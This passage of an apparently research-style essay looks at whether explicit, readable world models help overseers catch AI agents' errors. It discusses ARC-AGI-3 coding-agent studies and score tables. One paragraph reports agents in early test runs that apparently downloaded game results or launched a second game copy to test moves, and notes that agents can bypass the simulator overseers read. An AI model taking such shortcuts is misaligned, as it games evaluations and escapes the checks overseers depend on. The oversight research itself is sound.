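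2. Train a neural network on transitions from the damaged model until the two make the same predictions, including the wrong ones about plates with something on them.
3. Use both models with the same planner, so that the agent behaves the same way with either.
4. Randomly assign overseers to four groups. One can only read the explicit model, another can read and run it, a third can only run the network, and a fourth can run the network and also has probes and similar tools.
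5. Give everyone the same time, and include undamaged models so that false alarms count.

Overseers who can read and run the explicit model can get the same predictions as those who can only run the network, so any difference between the groups would come from the text. The researchers would repeat the experiment with the other kinds of error, and record how long each overseer took and whether they found the error before the robot acted. If each overseer judged one damaged model, distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 45% one would take about 170 overseers per group. Using language models as overseers would be much cheaper than hiring that many people.

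The copied network would be tidier than a network trained on kitchen video, which might model mugs correctly but plates incorrectly, and might represent shards that no predicate describes. A companion experiment should therefore train both models on the same recordings, let overseers correct the errors they find, and count the accidents that remain. A developer choosing between the two needs this comparison because it includes the errors that each kind of model starts with.

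### Whether the agent follows its written model

The case for reading an explicit model assumes that the model determines what the agent does. That assumption holds if a planner chooses every action and searches only that model.

A coding agent, which is a language model that can read, write and run files, may keep a Python model of its environment as one file among many, but it doesn't have to act on that file. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes such an agent, built for ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It writes a simulator of the game, checks it against everything it has seen so far, and plans with it.

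One of the programs Rodionov supplied uses the agent's model to predict the next screen, makes the move, compares the predicted screen with the actual one, and stops the plan if they differ. The agent's instructions were to use this program as early as possible, but it also had direct access to the game and could bypass the program. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games, but that score doesn't show how many of its moves came from the simulator.

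In earlier test runs, one agent appeared to have downloaded a record of results for the game it was playing, and another appeared to have started a second copy of its game to try out moves. Rodionov discarded the results of these runs and closed the loopholes. An overseer who read only the simulator would have had little chance of noticing either shortcut, because neither depends on what the simulator contains.

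Agents also succeed with wrong ideas about the rules. In 119 successful attempts by language models at ARC-AGI-3 games, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) found 593 wrong conclusions about how the games work. The models later corrected 451 of these and succeeded despite the other 142. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with access to a world model often chose not to use it, though its experiments date from January or earlier.

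An overseer could test whether a file matters the way researchers test a probe, by changing one rule in the file and checking whether the agent's moves change to match. A stricter solution is to let the agent act only through a planner that uses the model. That would restore the main advantage of a readable model, but the agent could no longer act on good ideas that its model does not yet contain.

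### Whether explicit models pay for themselves

If explicit models improved agents' performance, developers would keep them without being asked, and overseers would benefit too. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) tested the effect on performance by comparing four versions of an agent on the same 25 games. The first only had to keep notes on the game in English. The second also had to maintain a simulator and planning code. The third was also prompted repeatedly to simplify its code. The fourth had all of these requirements, plus a fixed structure for the code and programs that checked whether the simulator reproduced every recorded screen exactly.

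All four agents could write and run Python, so even the agent with notes could use short scripts. The score, out of 100, combines the share of levels completed with how few actions the agent needed compared with first-time human players. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how much reasoning the language model does.

| Language model and effort | Notes | Code | Simplified code | Verified code |
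|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Verified code scored highest in every row, but unverified code scored lower than notes in three of the four, including both with GPT-5.5. Writing a simulator takes work, and an unchecked one can mislead the agent. Averaged over the four versions, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the score by about 24 points at either effort level, more than the gap between any two versions in the same row.

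Rodionov then used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to compare an agent with notes to one with verified code. At extra high effort, the agent with verified code completed all 183 levels and scored 99.0, while the agent with notes left five levels unsolved and scored 92.3. At maximum effort, both completed every level, scoring 98.8 with verified code and 96.0 with notes. The agent with notes used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

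Across all six comparisons, verified code beat notes by 2 to 13 points but used 1.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens, weighted by price. Developers have a reason to keep verified code if they want the best score or want to finish every level with less reasoning effort, but those who mainly want to keep costs low could reasonably use notes with a strong language model. People could still read the notes, but software couldn't run them to find errors, and the agent would be even less bound to follow them than it is to follow a simulator.

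The evidence is limited because each version played each game only once, and results for a single game can vary a lot. On one game, verified code with GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 while notes scored 90.6. The games were also public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released, so the models may have learned about them in training. Where scores are close to 100, there is little room for any version to show an advantage. Still, the results give reason to doubt that developers will maintain explicit models for performance alone. If overseers need these models, somebody may have to require them or pay for the extra computation.

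The case for code is stronger when an agent has to predict many steps ahead. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with a language model that predicts one step at a time, in three small simulations with known rules. The programs were exactly right in all 24 tests of 20 steps each, while the language model was never exactly right. The language models tested were small, so the gap would probably be narrower with better ones. The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues cites accuracy of about 99% per step in some text environments. But if errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right at that rate is about 82% over 20 steps and 37% over 100.

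A program avoids this only if its rules are right. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it runs and meets certain declared conditions, such as a quantity never becoming negative. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed these checks, although none handled every case correctly. An exact simulator with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time, so the mistake is at least easier to trace.

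### Images, contact and hybrids

Schwoebel and colleagues limit their method to environments that people can describe with named variables and rules, such as inventories, schedules and markets. They leave raw-pixel environments to learned models. A camera image of a kitchen contains many thousands of colour values, and nobody can write a useful operator that specifies how each one changes when a robot's gripper moves.

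Physical contact is difficult for a different reason. Physics simulators are explicit programs with readable equations, but a household robot rarely has good measurements of all the inputs they need. Whether a glass stays upright on a tilting plate, for example, depends on friction, weight, wetness and the gripper's exact path. Engineers can write a cautious operator, which is easier to check but rules out some safe lifts, or train a network on examples.

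Hybrid models use code for the parts whose rules people can state, and neural networks for the rest. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simulated businesses. A language model writes code for the predictable effects, such as paying for supplies, and proposes a graph of which uncertain quantities depend on which others. Neural networks then estimate the probabilities. In a coffee-shop simulation, a planner using this model ended 50 days with a budget of about 9,950, compared with 4,850 when the model treated the uncertain quantities as independent.

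The finished graph had a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk, which anyone reading the graph could question. It also had a link from customer satisfaction to the number of customers, which shows only that the first affects the second. The network behind that link determines whether higher satisfaction brings in more customers or fewer, and how many, so an overseer has to run the network to find out.

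*Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) separates events from appearance. A coding agent maintains the state of a virtual world in code, which determines, for example, whether an attack is close enough to hit. The code also produces a rough video of where everything is. A video model turns this video into realistic images and supplies the details of movement and physical interaction.

If this system modeled a kitchen, the code might record that the plate moved to the side table, while the video model determined how the glass on it rocked when the plate tilted. The video could show the glass falling while the code still listed it as standing on the plate, so an overseer who read only the code would miss the fall.
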